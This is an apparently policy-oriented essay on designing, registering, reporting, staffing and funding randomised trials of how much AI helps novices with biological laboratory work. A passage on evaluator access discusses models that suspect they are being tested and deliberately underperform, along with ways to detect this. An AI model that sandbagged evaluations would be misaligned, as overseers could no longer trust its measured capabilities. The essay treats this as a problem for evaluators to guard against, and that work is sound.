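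The law allows fines of up to $10,000 a day, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory professionals. That is a trivial sum for a frontier developer, but even a weakly enforced duty seems to help. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* found summary results on the registry for 46% of its sample. Other research found a rate of 77% among trials covered by US reporting mandates, though the two groups may differ in other ways.

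Some researchers avoid the deadline for reporting results by leaving a finished trial marked as "ongoing", according to earlier work cited in *Misreporting of Patient-Relevant and Study Design Elements in Anesthesiology Randomized Controlled Trials*. An uplift trial should therefore have a calendar date for publication, which the organisers can move only by filing a public amendment.

### Honest plans for weak trials

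Registration can show that researchers followed their plan, but not that the plan was good. A developer could register a trial with 30 people per arm, very hard tasks and a pass rule of "no significant uplift", then follow it exactly and publish on time. The trial would still be poor evidence, and registration would make it look more credible.

A developer can also select favorable tasks before it registers. Suppose it privately pilots ten tasks and registers the three on which AI helped least. The trial would follow its plan but still understate how much AI helps. The plan should therefore list every earlier pilot and its results, with a signed statement from the developer that there were no others.

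In a registered report, a journal's reviewers assess the plan before the researchers collect data, so they can object to a weak design while there is still time to change it. If the journal accepts the plan, it commits to publishing the paper whatever the result, provided the researchers do what they proposed. The reviewers of an uplift trial should include people who expect AI to help novices and people who don't.

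### Predicting the result

Registered predictions are forecasts that people record before they know the outcome. They can expose a weak design if the organisers ask for them early enough. Outsiders could predict the trial's result for a harmless model and for a dangerous one. If they expect nearly the same result from both, the trial isn't worth running.

Predictions also make it harder to claim afterwards that the result was obvious. In August 2025, the last month of its trial, Active Site approached the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results were known. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the respondents' median forecasts for success at all three core tasks in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

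| Group | Internet only | AI and internet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Everyone surveyed | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. Virologists did worst despite knowing the most about the work, but each group was so small that the differences could be due to chance.

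The trial was too small to rule out a doubling of novices' odds of success, but large enough to refute the median forecast that 27% of novices with AI would complete the tasks. If that forecast were right, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would be about one in a million.

The forecasters also estimated the probability that humans would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median was 0.3%, but the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again after learning the trial's results: 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%. Among the 15 people whose trial forecasts had been most accurate, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

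This modest change seems reasonable, even for such a surprising result, because the question covered laboratory accidents as well as attacks, and a trial of novices has little bearing on accidents. Such a trial also doesn't show how many people want to cause an outbreak.

Parry and colleagues also asked how future results would change estimates of outbreak risk. If a repeat in 2026 found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median estimate would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half of the novices succeeded, it would be 1.3%. Developers should also register in advance how much different results would worry them, because that would make the results harder to dismiss later.

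After learning the 2025 result, the forecasters expected 7% of the AI arm to succeed in a 2026 repeat, rising to 11% by 2030. If they are right about 2026 and the control arm's success rate stays near 6.6%, another trial of Active Site's size would have almost no chance of detecting the difference between the arms.

### When the plan itself is hazardous

A detailed plan could help someone do harm by showing which laboratory skills specialists consider the main obstacles to making a weapon, or how to measure success at each step. This risk matters less for a novice trial with harmless proxy tasks. Active Site has published its registration documents, which mostly had to specify ordinary laboratory work. The risk would matter more for a trial of experts attempting something new, or for one that touches on chemical or nuclear weapons.

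The organisers also have reasons to keep the tasks secret until the trial is over. Participants who could read the plan might study for the tasks in advance, and a developer might train its model on them. These reasons no longer apply after the trial, so the organisers can publish the tasks then.

| Arrangement | What it proves | Who can check | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public summary | The trial exists, with a stated size, pass rule and publication date | Everyone | Organisers can still change the details left out |
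| Sealed full plan | The plan hasn't changed, if the custodian is honest | Whoever may open it | The public has to trust the custodian |
| Published hash | A plan revealed later is identical to the original | Everyone, once they have the plan | It proves nothing if the plan stays secret |
| Deposit with a government body or trusted registry | An outside body has held the full plan since a known date | That body, and others if it makes a statement | The body may stay silent |

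A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. SHA-256, a widely used method, turns a document of any length into 64 characters. Changing a single digit in the document, such as making a five-point limit a six-point one, produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two documents with the same string. The organisers publish the string before the trial and the plan afterwards. Anyone can then calculate the plan's hash and check whether it matches the published string.

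A developer could still cheat by publishing hashes of ten different plans and later revealing only the plan that its model passed. A registry can prevent this by giving each trial one entry and requiring the organisers to account for every hash in it. Someone who guesses most of a secret plan's wording could also uncover the rest by trying many versions until one matches the hash. Organisers can prevent this by adding a long random string to the plan before calculating the hash, and keeping the string secret until they reveal the plan.

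If only part of a plan is dangerous, the organisers can divide it into sections and publish a separate hash for each, with its own random string. After the trial they might reveal eight of nine sections. A government specialist who has seen the ninth can confirm that it matches its hash and belongs in the plan. The public still has to trust the specialist's judgement about the content, but the organisers can't change that section without someone being able to tell.

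The arrangements work best together. Publishing a summary with a hash of each section of the plan, and depositing a full copy with a government body, would cost very little compared with a $1.9 million trial. The summary should always include the pass rule and the consequences, because they contain no laboratory detail and are the parts a developer would most want to change.

### What the report should disclose

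*STREAM (ChemBio)* has 28 criteria for reporting evaluations, refined with feedback from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Each criterion has a minimum requirement and a fuller one. The criteria cover only the reporting, so a thorough account of a bad test can score full marks.

Its first version covers benchmarks, not uplift trials, but an appendix gives preliminary advice on trials drawn from interviews with people who have run them. It recommends that a report on an uplift trial explain:

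- how the organisers chose the tasks and measures, and whether specialists advised them
- what kind of person the participants were meant to represent, and how the organisers recruited them
- what size of effect the trial could detect
- which models, tools and safeguards the AI arm had, and how much training and experience with AI
- what the organisers did about cheating and contamination, and any notable cases

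Several of the benchmark criteria would also suit trials. Developers should explain how each piece of evidence contributed to their conclusion, and what evidence would have changed it. They should predict how much the model's performance might improve over the next three to six months, or over 12 to 24 months if they will publish its weights. They should also state how long the safety team had to consider the results before release, and describe any serious disagreements about what the results meant.

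Developers fell well short of this in spring 2025. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the standard. At least one report met at least the minimum for 16 of the 23 criteria the paper summarises. No report met the other seven, which included stating concrete conditions that would have falsified the developer's conclusions. The Gemini report met at most five of 19 applicable criteria on any one test, even counting partial credit.

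Their comparison of the o3 report with later tests shows how missing details can mislead readers. OpenAI used a multiple-choice version of a virology test, on which o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. On the harder version that SecureBio recommends, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Someone who read only OpenAI's report could have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

All three authors helped write the standard, but two of them scored most evaluations independently, and they invited each company to dispute the scores. The reports came out before the standard, so the scores are a baseline and don't show how developers responded to it. The scores are probably better than the industry average because Reed and colleagues chose unusually detailed reports.

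A complete report can still mislead readers who read only the summary. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* describes 15 antidepressant trials that journals published with negative results, five of which had abstracts that concluded the treatment worked. The summary of an uplift trial, and any press release, should therefore begin with the result for the registered main outcome and its confidence interval. Analyses that the researchers added later can follow, labelled as such.

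### Who may hold something back

Someone has to be able to remove dangerous details from a report without being able to suppress an unwelcome result. The best protection is to separate protocols, troubleshooting advice and chat logs, which can be dangerous, from the number of people who succeeded in each arm of the trial, which rarely is.

The registered plan should list facts that nobody may withhold: that the trial took place, which models it tested, how many people were in each arm and how many succeeded, and whether the model passed. For everything else, the reviewers can decide what to remove from a draft report with the results left blank, before the team learns which arm did better. That way, they can't be stricter with unfavourable results than with favourable ones. After unblinding, the team fills in the numbers, and the reviewers would look again only at passages added because of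 something unexpected.

Neither the developer nor a funder should have a vote on these decisions. A developer can reasonably ask reviewers to protect a trade secret or the details of a jailbreak, and it should have a couple of weeks to point out factual errors. The evaluator shouldn't decide alone, since it may want the publicity. A small panel of biosecurity specialists with no financial tie to the developer or the evaluator would be better. The panel should record the reason for every removal and publish the number of removals in each category. If it misses its deadline, the protected facts should still be published.

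*STREAM (ChemBio)* adds a check on what the panel removes. A developer can leave out sensitive details without losing credit if it shares them with an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publishes that body's statement about them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) sets out reporting tiers for evaluations, including uplift studies, which suggests that developers accept giving different readers different amounts of detail.

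The strongest objection to this scheme is that publishing a result can be hazardous. An attacker who learned that a particular model triples novices' success rate would know which model to use. This risk can justify a short delay in publication while the developer strengthens its safeguards, much as security researchers often give a software company 90 days to fix a flaw before they describe it publicly. The government should receive the result immediately, and the plan should set the maximum delay. A delay helps less if the developer has already published the model's weights.

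Some outside evaluators already insist on publishing their own findings. Where public disclosure is appropriate, SecureBio releases its own report or statement alongside the company's, so that nobody takes its findings out of context, and it publishes corrections to its own reports. That is a good rule, but a nervous developer would argue about when disclosure is "appropriate". The contract should specify who decides, and developers should sign it before the trial starts, when they don't yet know whether the results will favor them.

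### Letting others reanalyse the data

The reanalysis of Active Site's notebooks changed the explanation for the trial's null result, and it was possible only because SecureBio and RAND could read the notebooks and chat transcripts. Hong and colleagues give public links to their registration documents and code, but their paper doesn't describe how another researcher could apply to see the notebooks or transcripts. A trial team should decide this in its plan before recruitment, because participants have to consent to the sharing.

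Participants could still be identified after their names were removed. Active Site's control arm included only three people whose highest qualification was a bachelor's degree, and a classmate who knew one person's subject and usual session might recognise them in a table. The organisers could publish one row per participant with the arm, the result of each task and a few broad background categories, which would be enough to check the main analysis and try others.

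Chat logs and notebooks need tighter control, because they may contain personal details and answers from models with their filters off. Approved researchers could read them on a secure computer, without taking copies away. The organisation that holds the data should publish its approval criteria and the number of requests it refuses, and give the trial's critics access on the same terms as its supporters. Developers could ask for a hazard check on anything the researchers wanted to quote, but should have no say over who gets access or what the researchers conclude.

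## Who should run the trial and what access they need

Outsiders can use shared data to catch an evaluator's mistakes afterwards, but whoever runs a trial also makes many small decisions that no dataset records, such as when a supervisor should help someone who is stuck. Six kinds of organisation could run a trial, but each lacks something the work requires.

| Evaluator | Expertise | Laboratory | Legal powers and security clearance | Main pressure on its judgement |
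| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The developer | Knows the model best, but seldom runs laboratory trials | Usually has to rent one | Needs nobody's permission to test its own model; may have few cleared staff | Its own product is at stake |
| A contractor it hires | Laboratory work or trials, depending on the firm | Often its own | Only what the contract grants | The client can hire someone else next time |
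| A non-profit trial team | Recruiting, supervising and scoring volunteers | Rents or borrows one | Only what the contract grants; rarely has cleared staff | It needs access to the next model |
| A national laboratory | Biology, chemistry and sometimes nuclear weapons | Its own | Many cleared staff, but no power over developers | Its government's priorities |
| A government AI institute | Testing models | Can commission one | Can handle secret material; powers over developers vary by country | Its government may also want AI investment |
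| An accredited private auditor | Could assemble specialists for each job | Would subcontract | Whatever the accreditation scheme grants | It wants repeat business |

The last row is still largely a proposal. Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to do most of the checking of frontier developers, while governments accredit the auditors and punish negligent ones. They argue that governments struggle to hire enough specialists and keep up with new models, and that it is safer not to concentrate oversight in one institution.

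That argument is about audits of whole companies and seems weaker for laboratory trials. Much of the work in a trial is recruiting volunteers, keeping them safe and scoring samples blind, which public bodies have done in medicine for decades.

### Ten volunteers at Los Alamos

Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons for the US government, has run a very small wet-lab trial and written frankly about the trial's problems. The team recruited ten employees with no laboratory experience. Five, chosen at random, could use OpenAI's o1 model as well as the internet, and the other five had only the internet. Over three days, each person tried to get bacteria to take up a piece of DNA and make a harmless protein. Those who failed could try once more. The team then tested the finished samples for the protein.

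| Result | Internet only | AI and internet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finished all three days on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Sample contained the protein | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The first row looks like a threefold effect, but the gap in the last row is only one person. If AI made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this favourable to AI about a quarter of the time in the first row and half the time in the last.

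Specialists also helped volunteers who got stuck, for example by suggesting how to word another prompt, so that everyone got as far as possible. This was useful for learning where people fail, but it was a bad way to measure uplift, because a control who gets a hint from an expert is no longer relying on the internet alone. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* concludes that the task was probably too easy to show a difference between the arms, and that the help makes even that conclusion uncertain.

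The team learned more from watching the volunteers than from counting their successes. In early sessions, the volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could see and talk, and it often told them to press a red button on machines that had none. The problem seemed to disappear when the team switched to o1, although some volunteers complained that o1's long answers slowed them down.

Los Alamos paid for the trial with its own research money, and its human-subjects board approved it. OpenAI provided access to the models, and two of its staff gave technical help. The team notes that US researchers without federal funding may not need a board's approval, but recommends getting it anyway. A developer that runs its own trial should follow that advice, because the board may be the only outside body able to stop the trial.

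### Results without the numbers

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, has tested more than 30 frontier AI systems since November 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes an uplift study done on paper. Non-experts who used frontier models to write instructions for a virology procedure had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible plan, compared with people who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

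The institute gives the odds ratio but not the two success rates. An odds ratio of 4.7 would mean that about 20% of the AI group succeeded if 5% of the internet group did, or about 82% if half of the internet group did. The institute has also confirmed in a wet lab that selected AI-written protocols work, but this doesn't show that a novice could follow them.

The institute's claim about hands-on work is even harder to assess. It writes that in its internal studies, novices with a language model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It doesn't say how many people took part, how many succeeded or how a control group did, so the claim is not evidence of uplift. The link with heavier use is also weak evidence, because keen participants may ask more questions and work more carefully. Active Site found no such link for cell culture.

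The institute says it hopes to publish more of these results. It may have good reasons for caution, and officials may have seen the full figures. But without numbers, the result is of little use to other governments or to developers deciding how to protect their own models.

Anthropic's laboratory pilots were small. Hong and colleagues count Anthropic's 2025 work among earlier hands-on studies that had ten or fewer participants, were short, or both. With five people per arm, a one-sided Fisher's test finds a significant benefit from AI only if the AI arm has at least four more successes than the control arm. If a model raised the true success rate from 20% to 80%, a trial of that size would miss the effect about 62% of the time. A developer can use such a pilot to find out what confuses people, but should not cite it as evidence that a model is safe.

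Little new laboratory evidence appeared in 2026. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, relies on the Active Site trial when it discusses novices doing laboratory tasks. The year's other large uplift studies, including the one by Zhang and colleagues, involved only work on a computer.

### Eight days with an unreleased model

Outside testing before a release is usually much quicker than a trial. SecureBio had access to two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from April 2 to April 9, 2026. SecureBio ran its benchmarks, and three biologists with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience spent about 22 hours questioning the models. The assessment involved no physical work. The newer version scored higher on SecureBio's virology test than every expert who had taken it.

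OpenAI had turned off the external filters that block biological content, but the model still refused many requests because of its training. On one set of protein-design tasks, it refused so often that SecureBio could draw few conclusions. It was also inconsistent, sometimes declining a task and then completing part of it while describing a safer alternative.

The assessment therefore measured a mixture of the model's ability and its tendency to refuse. SecureBio thought the refusals probably limited how much the model could help novices, but that it might still help experienced people plan. SecureBio did not systematically test how easily a determined user could get around the refusals.

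### Dividing the work

None of the six organisations has everything a trial needs, so it makes sense to divide the work. The UK did this for cybersecurity when UK AISI commissioned a randomised trial from RAND, described in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants attempted cybersecurity challenges so that RAND could measure how much AI helps attackers who are not experts.

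A similar arrangement would suit a wet-lab trial. A government institute would negotiate access with the developer and handle any secret information. A non-profit team would design the trial, run it and analyse the results. The developer would supply the model and answer technical questions. If the developer disliked the result, it would find it harder to stop cooperating with a government than with a small non-profit.

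A national laboratory should replace the non-profit team for trials of chemical or nuclear work, or of experts attempting something new, because the laboratory has suitable buildings and staff with security clearances. The public would probably learn less about those trials.

Governments already expect to rely on outside evaluators. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the UK, the US, Japan and the European Union, calls them "crucial to supporting trusted adoption of advanced AI" in its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). But a government institute faces pressure too. It may belong to a ministry that is seeking investment from the developers being evaluated, and unless a law compels developers to cooperate, it needs their goodwill as much as any other evaluator does.

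### What the contract has to secure

As of December 2025, most outside evaluators had no more access than ordinary users, according to Brundage and colleagues. A laboratory trial needs much more, and only the developer can provide it. The evaluator should get the terms of access in writing before it recruits anyone.

Safeguards-off access requires removing both external filters and trained refusals, as the GPT-5.5 assessment showed. A trial that leaves the refusals in place can show what happens when safeguards work, but not what a user could do after getting around them. The evaluator has to protect this access carefully, since an attacker would want the same version of the model. Participants should use that version only on monitored computers in the laboratory.

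The evaluator also needs proof that the model it tests is the one the developer releases. A developer could supply a weaker version, deliberately or by mistake, or change the model between the trial and the launch. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors check this with statistical signatures. For example, an evaluator could ask both models the same harmless questions many times and compare how often each answer appears. The frequencies should match closely if the models are identical, and will usually differ on some questions if they are not.

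Removing trained refusals makes this check harder because it changes the model and therefore its signature. The developer should then document exactly what it changed. The evaluator can test both versions on harmless laboratory questions to confirm they are equally capable.

Recent models often suspect that they are being tested and may withhold effort. A null result could mean that the model held back, which novices are the least likely to notice. To check, the evaluator can ask about the same laboratory step in a conversation that doesn't look like a test and compare the quality of the advice. An evaluator with access to the model's internal activity can also look for signs of deliberate underperformance, although UK AISI found that this worked less well on a larger model doing complex work than on small models.

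Eight days of access is enough for benchmarks but not for a trial like Active Site's, which needed eight weeks in the laboratory alone. The contract should give the evaluator time to practise with the model beforehand, prevent the developer from withdrawing or altering the version being tested before the trial ends, and set usage limits high enough for many people to use the model at once.

The evaluator must be free to choose the tasks, the participants and the pass rule. The developer can comment on the design, but the evaluator should publish those comments so readers can see what the developer suggested. Brundage and colleagues also want developers to promise not to read, keep or train on an evaluator's prompts or the model's answers without the evaluator's consent. A developer that read the chats during a trial could tell how the AI arm was doing while the scientists scoring the samples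 were still blinded.

The contract should include the right to publish everything except hazardous details. In an essay that UK AISI summarises, the Canadian AI Safety Institute similarly argues for maximum transparency about an evaluation's purpose and methods, but for withholding material such as dangerous datasets and jailbreaks.

Protection from losing future access is the hardest term to negotiate. No company will promise access for ever, but it could promise access for two years or to its next three major models. It could also agree to end access early only for listed breaches, such as a leak, and let an independent arbitrator decide whether one had occurred. Brundage and colleagues say that if a developer withholds something without a good reason, the auditor should infer, as financial auditors do, that it would have counted against the developer.

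### How findings soften

An evaluator that depends on a developer for access may soften its findings even if nobody asks it to. Suppose nine of 75 novices succeed with AI and four of 75 succeed without it. The evaluator could report that it found no statistically significant uplift, or that the success rate more than doubled but the trial was too small to show whether the increase was real. Both statements are accurate, but the first is more likely to please the developer. An evaluator that hopes to test the developer's next model has a reason to prefer that statement, perhaps without realizing it.

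The same preference can affect earlier decisions, each of which is easy to defend. The evaluator might choose a task that the developer won't dispute, give the developer another week to comment on a draft, or leave out a worrying observation because it comes from only three participants.

Reports can also become milder on average without any evaluator changing its behaviour. For example, half of a large pool of equally honest evaluators might write mild reports and half blunt ones. If developers invite back 90% of the mild evaluators and 70% of the blunt ones after each trial, perhaps because they find the mild ones easier to work with, 78% of the remaining evaluators will be mild after five rounds of invitations.

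There seems to be no public case of an evaluator toning down a laboratory result under this kind of pressure. The best evidence comes from financial auditing, where Brundage and colleagues cite the failures at Enron and Wirecard as a warning about auditors who depend on a few large clients. An evaluator may depend even more on access to a frontier model than on money, because it can look for other funders but only the developer can provide an unreleased model.

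A longer contract helps, and so does writing the conclusions in advance. Before the trial, the evaluator can draft the opening sentences of its report for each possible result and deposit them with the plan. After the trial, it fills in the numbers and publishes the version that matches the result.

### How much to take on trust

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit of a developer can justify. An auditor relies heavily on what the company tells it at the lowest level and tries to detect deliberate deception at the highest.

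| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can examine | What it could still miss | Rough cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model, with filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Any intentional concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's internals, the model without any safeguards, internal safety documents and staff | Sophisticated fraud, or problems in areas it didn't sample | $1 million or more |
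| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and their internals, training data, and any decision or system | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus the computing hardware and unannounced inspections | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026, they did not yet consider the two highest levels feasible.

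The levels describe how much an auditor has to trust the company, not how good the experiment is. Even a trial with 840 novices would offer only limited assurance if the developer supplied the model and nobody checked which version it was. AAL-2 is the natural target for an uplift trial, because at that level auditors verify the model's identity and can remove every safeguard. But the cost estimates can't include much laboratory work, because Active Site's trial alone cost nearly twice the starting figure for AAL-2.

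### What counts as independent

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of organisations involved in outside evaluation, has published a first standard, AEF-1. According to Brundage and colleagues, AEF-1 bars payment that depends on the result and requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. It also covers evaluators' freedom to choose their methods, and disclosure of who did the work, what access they had and any limits on publication.

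The standard is a modest start. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage calls it an early "bronze standard" and wants a more detailed one. Even people who write the rules on independence find it hard to avoid ties to the industry. AVERI, the non-profit research institute that Brundage co-founded, belongs to the Forum, and its staff helped write AEF-1. Its donors include current and former employees of frontier developers, and five developers have offered it free use of their models. Brundage discloses this and says that no donor provides most of the money.

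The developers' own account, the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), is less demanding. It describes three uses for outside assessors. They can confirm a developer's tests by repeating or reviewing them, test its claims with their own methods, or provide expertise its staff lack.

A laboratory trial could fall under the second or third use. It is an independent test of the developer's claim if an outside team chooses the tasks and the pass rule. If the developer instead hires biologists to carry out a trial for its internal use, they are supplementing its staff. The developer could truthfully say that outside experts took part in either trial, so a report should state who designed the trial and who controlled the results.

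The two accounts also disagree about how independent an assessor has to be:

| Question | Frontier Model Forum | Brundage and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Can employees count? | Yes, for some open-ended testing, if they are sufficiently independent of the teams doing the internal assessments | No, internal audit is not independent enough on its own |
| How much should assessors see? | "The minimum information necessary" | Enough to verify the claims, with more access at higher levels |
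| Who decides when and how deeply to test? | The developer, depending on the model and its risks | The auditor can widen its inquiry as issues emerge |
| What must assessors be independent of? | Mainly the developer's judgement and methods | Also its money and commercial influence |

Some of the developers' caution is reasonable. Every extra person with access to a model's internals makes theft more likely, and a developer often knows best when a test will be informative. The Forum also presents its report as a description of current practice, not a standard. But a developer could follow that practice, choose a friendly assessor, show it very little and still say that a third party had checked the model. If a trial's result could delay a product, the developer's employees should not count as independent, however separate their team is.

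### Too few evaluators

Strict rules on independence would exclude many of the people who know the most. Brundage and colleagues note that many AI experts own shares in frontier developers. They propose barring lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit, but letting others take part if they disclose their holdings. Someone who recently left a developer could work on a narrow technical question without leading the audit.

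These rules should be easier to apply to a laboratory trial than to most AI audits. Safety officers, sample scorers and statisticians don't need a background in AI, so organisers can recruit them from universities and medical research. The few people who know how to get the best work out of a new model are the most likely to have ties to developers. The Frontier Model Forum reports that few experts have both that skill and deep knowledge of a field such as biology.

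Because of the shortage, a few organisations do much of the work. SecureBio builds biology benchmarks, tests unreleased models and runs uplift studies. It also took part in Rodriguez and colleagues' reanalysis of a trial that its own staff had helped with.

SecureBio's work has been valuable, and one experienced team may well do better than several new ones. But if SecureBio is wrong about which laboratory steps are hard, the same mistake could affect its benchmarks, its advice on trials and its reviews of the results, which would then seem to confirm one another. A dominant evaluator is also harder to replace if a developer cuts off its access.

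Two teams could run one large trial at two sites, with the same tasks and pass rule, because having more evaluators would not help if each ran a small trial of its own. Each team could score the other's samples without knowing which arm they came from. If the trial needed 840 people, each site would take 420. A large difference between the sites would suggest that one team's habits were affecting the result. Staff from a new team could train by working on an experienced team's trial before opening their own site.

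## Who should pay

Any leading developer and most rich governments could afford the roughly $10 million that an 840-person trial would cost. It is harder to find a payer with no stake in the result, or to arrange the payments so that the stake doesn't matter.

### What the money buys

METR compares the Active Site trial's $1.9 million cost with the costs of two leading biology benchmarks. The Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 troubleshooting questions, cost an estimated $0.4 million to develop. LAB-Bench, a broader set of questions about biological research, cost $2.9 million. Developers can reuse a benchmark on every new model, but models seem to beat experts on most benchmarks within months, so trials and benchmarks are closer in cost per year of useful life than they first appear.

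The $1.9 million may understate the cost of a repeat, because a team without Active Site's contacts might have to pay for the kind of help Active Site got from developers and research organisations. But a second team could save money by reusing the tasks. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that practitioners see "huge economies of scale" in sharing tasks between organisations.

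METR's point that most costs are fixed applies to adding another model, not to adding participants. At an assumed wage of $25 an hour, paying each participant for the 156 hours of sessions in Active Site's trial would cost $3,900, or about $600,000 for the whole trial, before materials and supervision.

Giving people a fourth model therefore costs little, but finding out which of the four helped them costs a lot. If Active Site had divided its 77 AI users among the three developers' models, each group would have had about 26 people and, at that arm's success rate, one or two successes. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, a trial would need about 560 people using each model to have a 90% chance of distinguishing a model that adds nothing from one that adds five percentage points.

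A lack of steady funding may partly explain the shortage of good staff that METR describes. After four people have spent more than a year on one trial, a one-off grant gives them little reason to stay together. Active Site expects data from a new novice study in 2026, according to MATS's *Active Site*, a project listing for research fellows. Several years of guaranteed funding would make it easier to keep staff and train them between trials.

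### When the developer pays

In the auditee-pays model, the developer chooses and pays the evaluator. Brundage and colleagues report that AI assessors generally rely on a mix of developer payments and philanthropy.

Medical companies have long paid for tests of their own products. A 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues found that industry-sponsored drug and device studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to report favourable results on efficacy. The sponsored studies were better blinded and did no worse on most other common checks for bias, such as how researchers assigned patients to groups. The difference may therefore come from choices that those checks don't cover, such as which rival treatment to test against. Similarly, if a sponsor picked the tasks for an uplift trial, the results could favour that sponsor even if the trial was as well blinded as Active Site's.

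Credit ratings are a closer parallel, because the company that issues a bond often pays for the rating. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two studies of such ratings. In one, an agency's internal surveillance team rated bundles of debt more accurately than its more business-minded ratings team, and the gap between the teams predicted later downgrades. The other compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

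A developer that pays for a trial may also control whether the results are published. Of the 16 uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners, three will probably never be published, for commercial or security reasons. Some of those reasons may be good, but a funder that owns the results can usually find a reason to withhold them.

### What happened in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to reduce this bias comes from factories in Gujarat, in western India. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. To discourage collusion, the state recertified auditors every two years, barred them from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row, and could strike them off for false reports. Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all told researchers that the audits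 were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors probably never took the readings they reported.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change the system for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random, over two years. For those plants:

- the researchers picked the auditor at random, and the plant had to use it
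- a central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit
- engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks
- in the second year, auditors whose readings best matched these back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, but back-checks showed that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious.

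Under the old system, 29% of readings across all pollutants falsely showed a plant to be within the limit. The reform cut that by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported compliance 18 percentage points less often when the pool was paying, so better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the improvement.

Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, it was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The size of the effect depends partly on a few ordinary plants with extreme readings. When the researchers capped those readings, the effect fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

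Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. The bonus probably helped, because reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonus began, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They also warn that the gains might shrink over a longer period, for example if back-checkers started colluding with auditors.

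### What carries over to the laboratory

The payment rules would be easy to copy. An evaluator that receives a fixed fee from a pool doesn't have to please a developer to get paid. The fee has to cover the work, though. In Gujarat, a very low price for an audit suggested that nobody had taken the readings. An offer to run an uplift trial for $300,000 should raise similar suspicion if the pass rule requires 840 people.

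The finding about firms that worked under both systems is encouraging because the field has so few evaluators. It may not have to replace organisations that have worked closely with developers, since they might report more frankly if somebody else paid them. The finding is also a reason for caution about relying on codes of conduct. Gujarat had certification, rotation and the threat of expulsion, but auditors still misreported when the plants chose and paid them.

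Random assignment is harder to copy because there are so few teams to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms at work in the first year of the experiment, while only one team has publicly run a large wet-lab trial. Even with a central pool, evaluators would still depend on a few developers for access to models.

The back-checks are the biggest difficulty. An engineering college could visit a factory and take the same readings, but checking an uplift result means repeating part of the trial. Suppose a second team repeated a fifth of an 840-person trial, with 84 people in each arm. If 6.6% succeeded in each arm, the repeat would measure uplift to within about 7.5 percentage points, which is too imprecise to check a claim that uplift is below five points.

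Cheaper checks can catch other problems. A second laboratory could score a random fifth of the samples, and an outside statistician could rerun the analysis. Inspectors could visit unannounced to see whether supervisors were giving hints or control participants were using chatbots. The fund could pay a bonus for close agreement with the second laboratory's scores. None of these measures would reveal badly chosen tasks.

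### Six ways to pay

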